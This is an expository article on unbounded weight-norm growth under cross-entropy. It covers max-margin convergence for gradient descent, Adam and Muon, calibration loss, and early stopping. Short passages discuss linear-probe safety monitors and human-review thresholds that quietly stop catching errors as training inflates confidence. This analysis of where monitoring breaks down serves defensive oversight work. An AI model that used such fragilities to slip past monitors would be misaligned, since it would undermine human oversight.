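# Unbounded weight-norm growth under cross-entropy and its effects on model confidence and oversight

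## Why cross-entropy has no finite optimum on separable data

Most classifiers minimise a loss function called cross-entropy during training, as do language models, which classify the next word among many candidates. A loss function condenses a model's errors on its training examples into one number, and training adjusts the model's weights, the tunable numbers inside it, to lower that loss. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, no finite setting minimises cross-entropy, because larger weights can always reduce it a little further. Training that does not limit the size of the weights therefore keeps enlarging them.

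The size of the weights matters because it affects how confident a model's predictions are. People use that confidence to decide which cases to send to a human reviewer, or to set off an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Mathematicians have proved what happens as the weights grow in the simplest models. For large neural networks, the evidence is mostly experimental and has gaps. It is even less clear whether growing weights also disturb the tools used to read a network's internal state.

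### From scores to losses

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the division, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes, a single score s, the difference between the two logits, is therefore enough. The probability of the positive class is the logistic function of s, 1/(1 + exp(-s)), and s is the log-odds, the logarithm of the positive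 class's probability divided by the negative class's.

Cross-entropy on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and about 2.3 if it shows a dog. For two classes, let the label y be +1 or -1 and let u = ys, which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is then log(1 + exp(-u)), the logistic loss. The same formula covers any number of classes if u is the logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others. The log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, a smooth version of their maximum. For the chicken, the margin is 0.80, and log(1 + exp(-0.80)) is 0.37, the same loss as before.

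### One example and one weight

For a model with a single weight w and one training example with input 1 and label +1, the score is w and the loss is log(1 + exp(-w)). The slope of the loss is -1/(1 + exp(w)), which is the negative of the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

| Weight w | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | -0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | -0.119 |
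| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | -0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | -0.000045 |

The prediction is correct as soon as w is above zero, but nothing special happens to the loss there. It goes on falling, and its slope is negative at every finite weight. A minimum would need a slope of zero, so there is none. The loss has an infimum of zero, a floor that it approaches as closely as one likes and never touches. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weight a small step down the slope, pushes w to the right ever more slowly and finds no place to stop. (Squared error with a target of 1 would reach its minimum at w = 1 and stay there.)

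The argument also holds for many examples and many weights. A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector v gives every training example a positive margin. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that the loss then has no finite minimum. Moving any weight vector slightly in the direction of v changes each example's loss in proportion to the slope at its current margin, which is negative, times the margin that v gives it, which is positive. The total change is therefore negative, so the loss can be reduced from every finite point. The loss is strictly positive everywhere, as Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, but it tends to zero as the weights grow in the direction of v.

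*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) makes the same observation about softmax classifiers with one correct label per image, noting that the optimum is "not achievable for finite" logits. The problem remains in deep networks. If a network ends in an ordinary linear layer and classifies its training set correctly, multiplying that layer's weights and biases by a number above one multiplies every logit by the same number and lowers the loss on every example.

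### Scale and direction

In a linear classifier, the direction of the weight vector determines which side of the decision boundary each input falls on. The vector's length, or weight norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and it scales the logits. Multiplying all the weights by five multiplies every logit by five. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged, because the largest logit is still the largest, but it raises the model's confidence. With two classes, increasing the logit gap from 2 to 10 raises the probability of the predicted class from 0.88 to 0.99995.

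On separable data, then, a classifier that has found a correct direction can go on reducing its training loss by stretching alone. (The direction keeps moving too: under gradient descent it settles toward the max-margin direction, the one that puts the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary.)

Scaling up the logits lowers the loss only on inputs the model already classifies correctly. With a gap of 2 between the two logits, the loss is 0.127 for a correct prediction and 2.127 for a wrong one. With a gap of 10, the loss is almost 0 for a correct prediction and about 10 for a wrong one. Widening the gap beyond 2 can therefore reduce the loss on a correct prediction by at most 0.127, while the loss on a wrong one rises about one for one with the gap, without limit. Suppose a model has a gap of 2 on each of 100 new inputs and classifies 90 correctly. Its average loss is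 0.33. Multiplying the logits by five raises the average to 1.00, although no prediction changes. The gap that minimizes the average loss on these inputs is log(90/10), or about 2.2, which is close to the model's original gap.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a fixed model and a labelled dataset, and treat the loss as a function of one positive number that multiplies all the logits. The loss keeps falling as this multiplier grows if every prediction is correct, but a single multiplier minimizes it if at least one prediction is wrong. Engineers use this to correct overconfident models through temperature scaling, in which they fit the multiplier on held-out data, usually as a temperature that divides the logits. If the held-out set is too small to contain a mistake, the fitted temperature goes to zero and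 the model becomes more overconfident than before, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping the multiplier at 1.

Suppose a model classifies every training example correctly but occasionally makes errors on new inputs. Scaling up its logits always lowers its training loss, but its loss on new data is lowest at some finite scale. Because the training loss keeps falling past that scale, it doesn't indicate where to stop.

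### When labels disagree

The lack of a finite optimum depends on the data being separable. Suppose a training set contains the same input ten times, with the label +1 on seven copies and -1 on three. No classifier can get all ten right, because it has to give identical inputs identical scores. The average loss at score s is 0.7 log(1 + exp(-s)) + 0.3 log(1 + exp(s)), and its slope is p - 0.7, where p is the probability that the model gives to +1. The slope is zero when p is 0.7, so the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at s = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss rises to 0.73 at a score of 2 and 3.0 at a score of 10.

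The best logit is the log-odds of the label frequencies. *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, where predicting 0.6 and 0.4 gives the lowest expected loss. This follows from Gibbs' inequality, which implies that average cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted distribution equals the true one. If an input always carries the same label, the split is 100/0 and the log-odds are infinite.

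Statisticians knew the linear version long before deep learning. *Maximum likelihood* means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) credits Albert and Anderson with the theorem that logistic regression has such an estimate if and only if the data points overlap, meaning that every linear boundary leaves at least one point on the right side and at least one on the wrong side. There is also no finite solution in the borderline case, where some boundary puts no point on the wrong side but passes exactly through a few.

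Overlap depends on the model as well as the data. If the ten copies above were ten slightly different photos, a model with enough weights to tell them apart could separate the seven from the three. The data would then be separable for that model, and the finite optimum at 0.85 would disappear, even though the labels were just as uncertain as before.

### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 of which should be correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

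The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine predictions and five equal bins, the lowest two of which are empty.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
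|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where one confident prediction was wrong.

On the 100 inputs from earlier, the model's accuracy is 0.90. At a logit gap of 2 its confidence is 0.88, so its ECE is 0.02. Scaling the logit gap to 10 leaves accuracy unchanged but raises confidence to almost 1, so the ECE rises to 0.10.

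*V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate of ECE is biased, tends to be too high, and depends on the number of bins. A model with a low ECE is also not necessarily useful. In Pavlovic's example, seven out of ten pictures in a dataset show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. *Weight Decay*, another chapter of the same textbook, writes the shrinking factor as 1 - ηλ, where η is the step size and λ sets the strength. For plain gradient descent this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the squared weight norm. (For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, the two are no longer equivalent.)

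The penalty restores a finite optimum. In the one-weight example, the total slope is zero where 1/(1 + exp(w)) equals λw. The optimal weight is 3.36 when λ is 0.01, giving a probability of 0.966, and 5.24 when λ is 0.001, giving a probability of 0.995. Only λ, which an engineer picked, differs between the two cases, so the confidence on a perfectly fitted example reflects that setting as much as anything in the data.

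Early stopping doesn't change the loss. It ends training once performance on a held-out validation set stops improving, so the weights stay finite only because training stops. *Weight Decay* compares the two methods on a linear model with 200 weights and 300 noisy examples, trained on squared error. Without a penalty, the validation loss was lowest after two or three passes through the data and then rose. With weight decay, the validation loss fell to about the same minimum and stayed there however long training continued.

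Course notes from Duke University describe training on cross-entropy while monitoring the validation error rate. According to *Softmax Regression Implementation*, validation loss can rise while accuracy is still improving if the model becomes overconfident on a few mistakes. An engineer who decides when to stop training by error rate may therefore let the scale of the logits grow for much longer than one who goes by loss.

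### Activation monitors

An activation monitor is a small classifier that uses another model's activations, the numbers that model's layers compute while processing an input, to flag a condition such as a harmful request. The simplest kind is the linear probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes it as a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the vector of activations at a chosen layer.

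Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how later work turned them into safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. Probes are also much smaller than the models they monitor. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists 5,377 parameters for a linear probe on a language model with 27 billion. A linear probe trained with the logistic loss also has a weight norm, so scaling its weights affects its scores in the same way.

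An overseer who sets an alarm at a score of 0.9 depends on the scale of the scores, because the same ranking of inputs can put two cases above that threshold or two hundred. The overseer depends just as much on the model's internal representation staying stable. A probe fitted to one version of a model works on the next only if the new version still encodes the condition in nearly the same way, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* calls the "preserved-representation assumption".

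## Gradient descent on a linear classifier with separable data

When a linear classifier can separate its training data, gradient descent increases the norm of its weights without bound. The norm grows logarithmically with the number of steps, and the direction of the weight vector converges to the max-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues proved both results, and later work on other losses, step sizes and optimisers builds on their theorem.

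### The theorem

It helps to multiply each input by its label, +1 or -1, so that a correct classification always means a positive score. The margin of example x under weights w is then simply w·x. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The training data are linearly separable.
- The loss is positive, falls steadily toward zero as the margin grows, and has a slope that changes smoothly.
- The loss has an exponential tail, meaning that at a large margin u its slope is very close to -exp(-u), up to constants.
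- The step size η is fixed and below 2/(βσ²). Here β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change (it is 1/4 for the logistic loss), and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, a measure of how far the data stretch in their longest direction.

Under these assumptions, and from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which finds the widest possible gap between two classes. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Since log t grows faster than the residual, w(t) converges in direction to ŵ. The starting point and the step size affect only the residual.

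With more than two classes, each class k has its own weight vector. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all separable datasets, this vector after t steps equals ŵ_k log t plus a bounded residual. The vectors ŵ_k have the smallest total squared length that keeps the correct class's logit at least 1 above every other logit on each training example. After t steps, the correct logit therefore exceeds every other logit by at least log t minus a bounded amount on each example.

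### Why the closest examples take over

Gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient toward zero. On separable data, no finite weight vector has a zero gradient, so the weight norm and every training margin grow without bound.

Each step of gradient descent adds to the weights a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by the size of the loss's slope at its margin, which is about exp(-margin). If one example has margin g and another has margin 2g, the second contributes about exp(-g) times as much as the first, which is 37% when g is 1 and 0.005% when g is 10. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, therefore come to supply almost the whole gradient and largely determine the direction of the weights.

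After a long time, the weights consist almost entirely of accumulated support vectors, and the starting point no longer matters. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. The support vectors share the same margin, and every other example has a larger one. These are the optimality conditions of the SVM problem, so the limit must be the direction of ŵ.

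The growth is logarithmic because the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows. If each step raises the smallest margin u by an amount proportional to exp(-u), then exp(u) rises by a roughly constant amount per step, so u grows like log t. Most of the full proof shows that the limit exists and that the approximation errors, such as the remaining gradient contributions from examples with larger margins, are small in total compared with log t.

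### A dataset with four support vectors

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with points in the plane. The positive class has support vectors at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative class has them at (-0.5, -1.5) and (-1.5, -0.5). The shortest vector that gives all four a margin of 1 is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Its length is about 0.71, so the diagonal boundary between the classes is 1/0.71, or about 1.41, from each of the four points.

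Suppose these four points are the whole training set. The paper's step-size rule, 1/σ², gives η = 1/8. If training starts from zero, symmetry keeps the two weights equal, so the direction is right from the first step and only the length changes. The residual also tends to zero. After ten steps, every training point has a margin of 2.26, already close to log 10 (2.30).

A test point from the positive class at (0.5, -1.5) has ŵ·x = -0.5, so the classifier misclassifies it. If we ignore the residual, its score at step t is -0.5 log t, and the model's odds for the wrong class are √t to 1.

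| Step | Weight norm | Loss per training example | Confidence in the wrong class | Loss on the test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 4.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

The test point and the decision boundary are the same in every row. From one row to the next, the model has only trained for longer on four points that it classified correctly from the first step.

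By the same calculation, the odds of the predicted class for any input x are t raised to the power |c|, where c = ŵ·x. The exponent |c| is the input's distance from the boundary divided by that of the closest training examples, the support vectors, so an input half as far away as they are has |c| = 0.5. The predicted probability thus depends on both the input's position and the length of training, and a user who sees only the probability can't separate the two.

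### How fast each quantity changes

Soudry and colleagues derive the following rates for the logistic loss and other losses with an exponential tail.

| Quantity | Behaviour after t steps |
|---|---|
| Training loss | falls like 1/t |
| Distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction | falls like 1/log t for almost all datasets |
| Gap between the current margin and the largest possible one, with weights scaled to length 1 | falls like 1/log t |
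| Validation loss, if ŵ misclassifies any validation point | grows at least like log t |

The training loss falls much faster than the direction improves. Halving the direction error requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps. A run that has taken 1,000 steps would need about a million in total, and its training loss would fall by a factor of about 1,000 along the way. A tiny training loss therefore does not show that the boundary has stopped moving. Soudry and colleagues demonstrated this on a dataset of four support vectors and twelve random points. The loss dropped as 1/t, while the angle to the max-margin direction shrank only logarithmically.

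However, Vardi cites a result by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a fairly large margin on most of the training examples long before it nears the limit, which is enough for the classifier to do well on new data.

### What a rising validation loss means

The validation loss of such a classifier usually falls and then rises. Soudry and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing weight norm rather than to overfitting, and argue that it "does not actually represent the model getting worse". While the loss rises, the margin may still be widening and the error rate may still be falling.

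Once the weights are long, only misclassified points add much to the loss, each by about the size of its score. The average loss on new data is therefore roughly log t times a constant, namely the average of -ŵ·x over the misclassified points, with all other points counted as zero. Suppose that one test point in a hundred is misclassified with ŵ·x = -0.5. These points add about 0.02 to the average loss at step 100 and 0.07 at step one million, although the error rate is 1% throughout. Soudry and colleagues conclude that engineers should decide when to stop by looking at the validation error rate. (An image classifier that they trained showed the same combination of rising loss and falling error.)

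That advice suits someone who only needs the predicted class, but it can mislead someone who uses the probabilities. Suppose a reviewer checks every case in which the model's confidence is below 0.9. The model's confidence on the misclassified point in the example is below that threshold until step 81 and above it from then on, so the reviewer stops checking that point. Raising the threshold to 0.99 delays this to about step 9,800, and any fixed threshold below 1 eventually fails in the same way. For this reviewer, the rising validation loss is a useful warning because it reflects how confident the model has become in its mistakes.

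In this simple model, temperature scaling can easily undo the growth in the scores, at least once the direction of the weights has settled. Further training then multiplies all the scores by a common factor. But someone has to refit the temperature after further training, because one chosen at step 10,000 is too low at step one million.

### Losses with other tails

Whether the closest examples alone come to determine the boundary depends on how quickly the slope of the loss fades. With an exponential tail, an example twice as far from the boundary as the closest one eventually loses all influence. If the slope instead shrinks like 1/u², the slope at the farther example is always a quarter of the slope at the closer one, however large the weights become, so the farther example continues to affect where the boundary goes.

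In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) show that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction for a broad family of losses whose slope fades faster than every power of 1/u, provided that the weights and gradients converge in direction. With a polynomial tail such as 1/u², it generally converges to a different direction. The weights grow without limit in either case, but they grow faster with a heavy tail. For a single weight and a slope of -1/u², the weight grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of steps t, compared with log t for an exponential tail. After a million small steps, the cube root of t is 100, while log t is about 14.

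Among the losses compared, those with exponential tails let gradient descent approach the largest margin fastest at a fixed step size. Lighter tails are slower because their gradients vanish sooner. For example, if the slope of the loss decays like exp(-u²), the bound on the margin gap weakens from 1/log t to 1/√(log t).

Nacson and colleagues also sped up the process by dividing each gradient by its length, so that the steps don't shrink along with the gradient. For the exponential loss, the margin gap then falls at least as fast as log t divided by the square root of t. Leaving constants aside, that is 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.07 for ordinary gradient descent. The weights also grow faster, so the better boundary comes with more extreme probabilities, which is a drawback for users who care about calibration.

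### Larger steps

The original theorem requires a small step, which guarantees that the loss falls at every update. Engineers often use larger steps, and the loss then rises and falls on its way to zero. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that the same long-run behavior holds for the logistic loss at any constant step size, under mild conditions on the support vectors. The loss falls like 1/t, the weights grow like log t, and their direction converges to the max-margin direction at a rate of 1/log t. The constants in these bounds can become very large as the step size rises, so these rates may take many steps to appear.

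The exponential loss, exp(-u), has the same tail but doesn't share this robustness. Wu and colleagues give an example with two inputs, (γ, 1) and (γ, -1), both labelled +1, where γ is a small positive number. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), so the second weight should become negligible. With γ = 0.2, a step size of 4 and starting weights of (0, 1), the second weight goes from 1 to -8.4 and then to about 10,900, and it keeps changing sign at every step while the loss explodes. The logistic loss avoids this because its slope is never steeper than 1, however wrong a prediction is, while the slope of the exponential loss has no limit.

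Two other common changes to gradient descent matter less. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, led to the same direction. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small part of the data, also led to that direction.

### Adam and the max-norm margin

The max-margin direction also depends on the norm used to measure the weight vector's length. Gradient descent maximises the smallest margin for a given Euclidean length. It is one of the steepest descent methods, which at each step choose the update that lowers the loss most for a given update size, where size can be measured in any norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that such a method, applied to a linear model, maximises the margin measured in its own norm, as Gronich and Vardi (2026) recount in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth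 Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient. It divides this average by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the same amount per step, whether its gradient is large or small. This is close to steepest descent in the max norm, in which the length of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries.

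The choice of norm makes no difference on the four support vectors, since (0.5, 0.5) is the best direction under both norms. Soudry and colleagues produced a difference by multiplying the second coordinate of every point by 20, and after two million passes through the data Adam had still not reached the Euclidean solution. A calculation with just the four support vectors shows how much the two solutions can differ. The positive points are now (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10). The Euclidean solution is about (0.015, 0.098), which relies mostly on the second coordinate, while the max-norm solution is (0.087, 0.087). Both classify the training data perfectly, but they classify a new input at (3, -1) differently.

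Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with ε set to zero converges to the largest max-norm margin when its step size shrinks over time. If the step size falls like t to the power -a, with a below 1, the gap to that margin shrinks like an inverse power of t. This is much faster than gradient descent, whose gap to its own limiting margin shrinks like 1/log t.

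The same theorem implies that confidence grows quickly. For a step size proportional to 1/√t, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the training loss that falls exponentially in √t. The loss can only be that small if the margins grow at least in proportion to √t, far faster than log t.

Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that Adam with a positive ε converges to the Euclidean solution, as gradient descent does. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam in effect divides by a constant, so its updates become proportional to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replied that few people train long enough to see this. They ran Adam for a million steps on 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with ε at its usual 10⁻⁸ and with ε at zero. Both runs approached the max-norm solution, and their curves were almost the same.

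Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile the two results by describing how a single run changes over time. For a small ε, Adam first comes close to the max-norm solution. Its updates then become ordinary gradient steps, but the classifier hardly changes because the weights are already large and the steps small. Adam takes much longer to reach a given Euclidean margin larger than any max-norm solution has. With a step size proportional to 1/√t, the time until the updates become gradient steps grows like the square of log(1/ε), so lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ roughly quadruples it. The time until the classifier itself changes grows like a power of 1/ε. In their experiments on eight synthetic datasets, with ε as low as 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained after the updates had become almost pure gradient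 steps.

Their analysis also indicates that the smallest training margin at the changeover is about log(1/ε), give or take a constant, or 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. After that, the margins grow only logarithmically again. On the original four support vectors, gradient descent needs about 100 million steps to reach a margin of 18.4. An idealised Adam that moves both weights by 0.001 at every step needs 9,200. Real Adam is somewhat slower because its running averages still include earlier, larger gradients. A logarithmic growth rate is thus a poor guide to how quickly a classifier trained with Adam becomes overconfident.

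These results concern Adam runs that use the whole training set at every step. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam with one example per step and constructed datasets on which it converges to the Euclidean solution. On other datasets, it maximises a margin measured in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, reaches the max-norm solution at any batch size.

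Knowing which margin an optimiser maximises isn't enough to predict how well the classifier will do on new data. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) stresses this and cites constructed problems in which gradient descent and adaptive methods fit the same training set but have very different test errors. Test error depends on whether the optimiser's norm suits the data. Fan and Szepesvári note that Adam's late drift toward the Euclidean solution can raise or lower accuracy on new inputs, long after training error has reached zero.

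### Muon and the spectral margin

Engineers use Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, to train large language models. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. In its ideal form, Muon replaces every non-zero singular value of the gradient with 1 and subtracts a multiple of the result from the weights. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, accordingly showed that ideal Muon maximises the spectral margin.

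Computing singular values exactly takes a lot of compute, so practical implementations of Muon approximate. They divide the gradient by its length plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then apply a fixed polynomial five times to push the singular values toward 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that these shortcuts change the eventual result. As training proceeds, the gradient becomes tiny compared with the constant, and the polynomial multiplies such small inputs by a fixed factor. The updates therefore become gradient steps, and the weights stay within a bounded distance of those gradient descent would produce. Muon then maximises the Frobenius margin, which is the Euclidean margin with the matrix read as one long vector, and its weights grow like log t.

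The simplest example has a single training input, a 2×2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution has diagonal entries of 0.4 and 0.2, a ratio of 2, and the spectral solution has two entries of 1/3, a ratio of 1. In experiments with a positive constant, the ratio moved toward 2. With the constant set to zero and five rounds of the standard polynomial, the ratio stayed between 5/9 and 3/4. This is below the ratio for either solution, and it means the first weight was smaller than the second.

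The proof covers full-batch training of linear classifiers. For the logistic loss, it requires a step size below 10⁻⁹ with the default settings and inputs of length 1. The experiments showed the same drift with the exponential loss and a step size of 0.05, so the effect isn't confined to the range the proof covers. Like Adam's drift, however, the effect concerns late training, and a real run may end well before then.

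Wu and colleagues also show how to keep the spectral margin by using a gentler polynomial and applying it more times per step as training goes on. The number of applications only has to grow like log t, but their schedule reaches 69 per step after a million steps, compared with the usual five.

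## A linear classifier with noisy labels and more parameters than examples

The max-margin theorem describes how the weights grow but doesn't establish whether the resulting confidence is correct. A probability near 1 is correct if the two classes never overlap, but false if the labels are partly random and the classifier fits them all anyway, as it can with enough parameters. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this noisy setting, gradient descent run to convergence is badly miscalibrated, while gradient descent stopped at the right time is not.

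### Random labels, separable data

In the model, each input x is a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its label is +1 with probability 1/(1+exp(-w\*·x)), where w\* is a fixed vector of true weights. A logistic classifier with weights w\* would therefore give the right probability for every input.

The standard deviation of the true score w\*·x across inputs determines how noisy the labels are. If it is 1, about two-thirds of inputs have a true probability between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a classifier with the true weights then misclassifies about 32% of new inputs, and no amount of training data can reduce the error below that.

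The training set is still separable because the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. A weight vector w fits all n labels if it solves the n equations w·x = y, one for each example. With at least n independent directions, these equations almost surely have a solution, which gives every example a margin of exactly 1. This works for any labels, including labels chosen at random.

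Separation often needs fewer dimensions than that. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, studied large problems with Gaussian inputs and found a sharp threshold, always below one half, in the number of features per example. Above it, the training data are almost certainly separable.

### Confidence at convergence

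Wu and colleagues consider any sequence of weight vectors whose lengths go to infinity while their directions converge. Along such a sequence, the expected loss on new inputs goes to infinity, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Gradient descent on separable data produces such a sequence, but the result holds for any optimiser that does.

Calibration error here means the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over inputs. This is stricter than the ECE. The two classes are equally common in this model, so a classifier that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its calibration error is positive because the true probabilities vary between inputs.

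The proof uses inputs that are at least a distance γ from the limiting decision boundary and have moderate true scores. Once the direction of the weights has nearly settled, the classifier's score on each of these inputs is at least γ/2 times the weight norm in absolute value. Its predicted probability therefore approaches 0 or 1 as the norm grows, while the true probability stays away from both. This means each input has at least a fixed chance of carrying the label the classifier rates less likely, and when it does, the loss is at least γ/2 times the weight norm. The expected loss therefore grows at least in proportion to the norm, which under gradient descent is at least as fast as log t.

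The constant in the proof is tiny. For true scores with a standard deviation of 1, it contains the factor exp(-20), or about two billionths. A direct calculation for the same case shows that the actual calibration error is much larger.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights w\* | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.043 |
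| w\* multiplied by a huge number | 68% | 100% | 0.118 |

The last row is the best case for a classifier with diverging weights, because any other direction gives a larger error. Even in this case, its probabilities are further from the truth than a constant prediction of 0.5. At least 32% of its predictions are wrong, and any fixed review threshold would eventually miss almost all of these errors.

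Collecting more data doesn't stop the weights from diverging if the number of dimensions grows along with it, because the training set remains separable.

### Stopping in time

Wu and colleagues start gradient descent from zero and stop as soon as the training loss falls to that of w\*, a rule that requires knowing w\*. They show that the excess logistic risk, which is the trained classifier's expected loss on new inputs minus that of w\*, then goes to zero as the training set grows.

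The argument rests on an inequality for gradient descent with a small step size η on any smooth convex loss L. For every comparison vector u,

‖w(t) - u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

With u = w\*, the inequality implies that the weights stay within a distance ‖w\*‖ of w\* as long as the training loss is above that of w\*. Their length is therefore at most twice that of w\*, and the final step adds only a little. For weights of limited length, the training loss is close to the expected loss on new inputs if the sample is large enough. The stopped classifier has a training loss no higher than that of w\*, so its expected loss can't be much higher than that of w\*.

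When the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the loss of w\* is about 0.60, while predicting 0.5 for every example gives 0.69. Gradient descent should therefore stop when the loss has fallen only a small part of the way from 0.69 to zero. Any further decrease comes from fitting noise and scaling up the weights.

Low excess logistic risk also guarantees accurate probabilities. The calibration error is at most half the excess risk, and the error rate is above the lowest possible rate by at most twice the square root of the calibration error. For example, if the excess risk is 0.02, the calibration error is at most 0.01 and the error rate is at most 20 percentage points above the lowest possible rate.

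With infinitely many dimensions, w\* may have infinite norm, so the comparison vector then keeps only the k most influential components of w\*. A larger k approximates w\* better but allows a larger norm, so k has to grow slowly with the sample size. With this choice of k, early stopping recovers the true probabilities in every problem that fits the model.

The paper includes a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples. The variance of the i-th input coordinate is 1/i², and the true weights are 1 for the first 100 coordinates and 0 for the rest. These values imply that the true weights would misclassify about 29% of inputs, so roughly 290 of the 1,000 training labels contradict the more likely class. When training was stopped at a suitable time, the expected loss and the error rate on new data were close to their best possible values. Both rose as gradient descent continued and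 fit every training label.

### The cost in accuracy

The error rate doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, so the rise in error in the simulation must come from a change in the vector's direction. The vector has to rotate away from w\* to fit the 290 contrary labels.

Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess error rate of every interpolating classifier, one that fits all its training labels. If the true score depends on only a few independent components of the input, and the number of dimensions exceeds the number of examples n by a factor of about log n, the excess error rate is at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to a trillion. Their simplest upper bound for early stopping halves with roughly 16 times as many examples, if w\* has a fixed length.

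*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a setting where the logistic model is wrong. It draws inputs from two Gaussian clouds, one per class, then flips each label with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, neither label has a true probability above 0.9 for any input, but a logistic classifier whose weights keep growing eventually gives one label more than 0.9 on almost every input.

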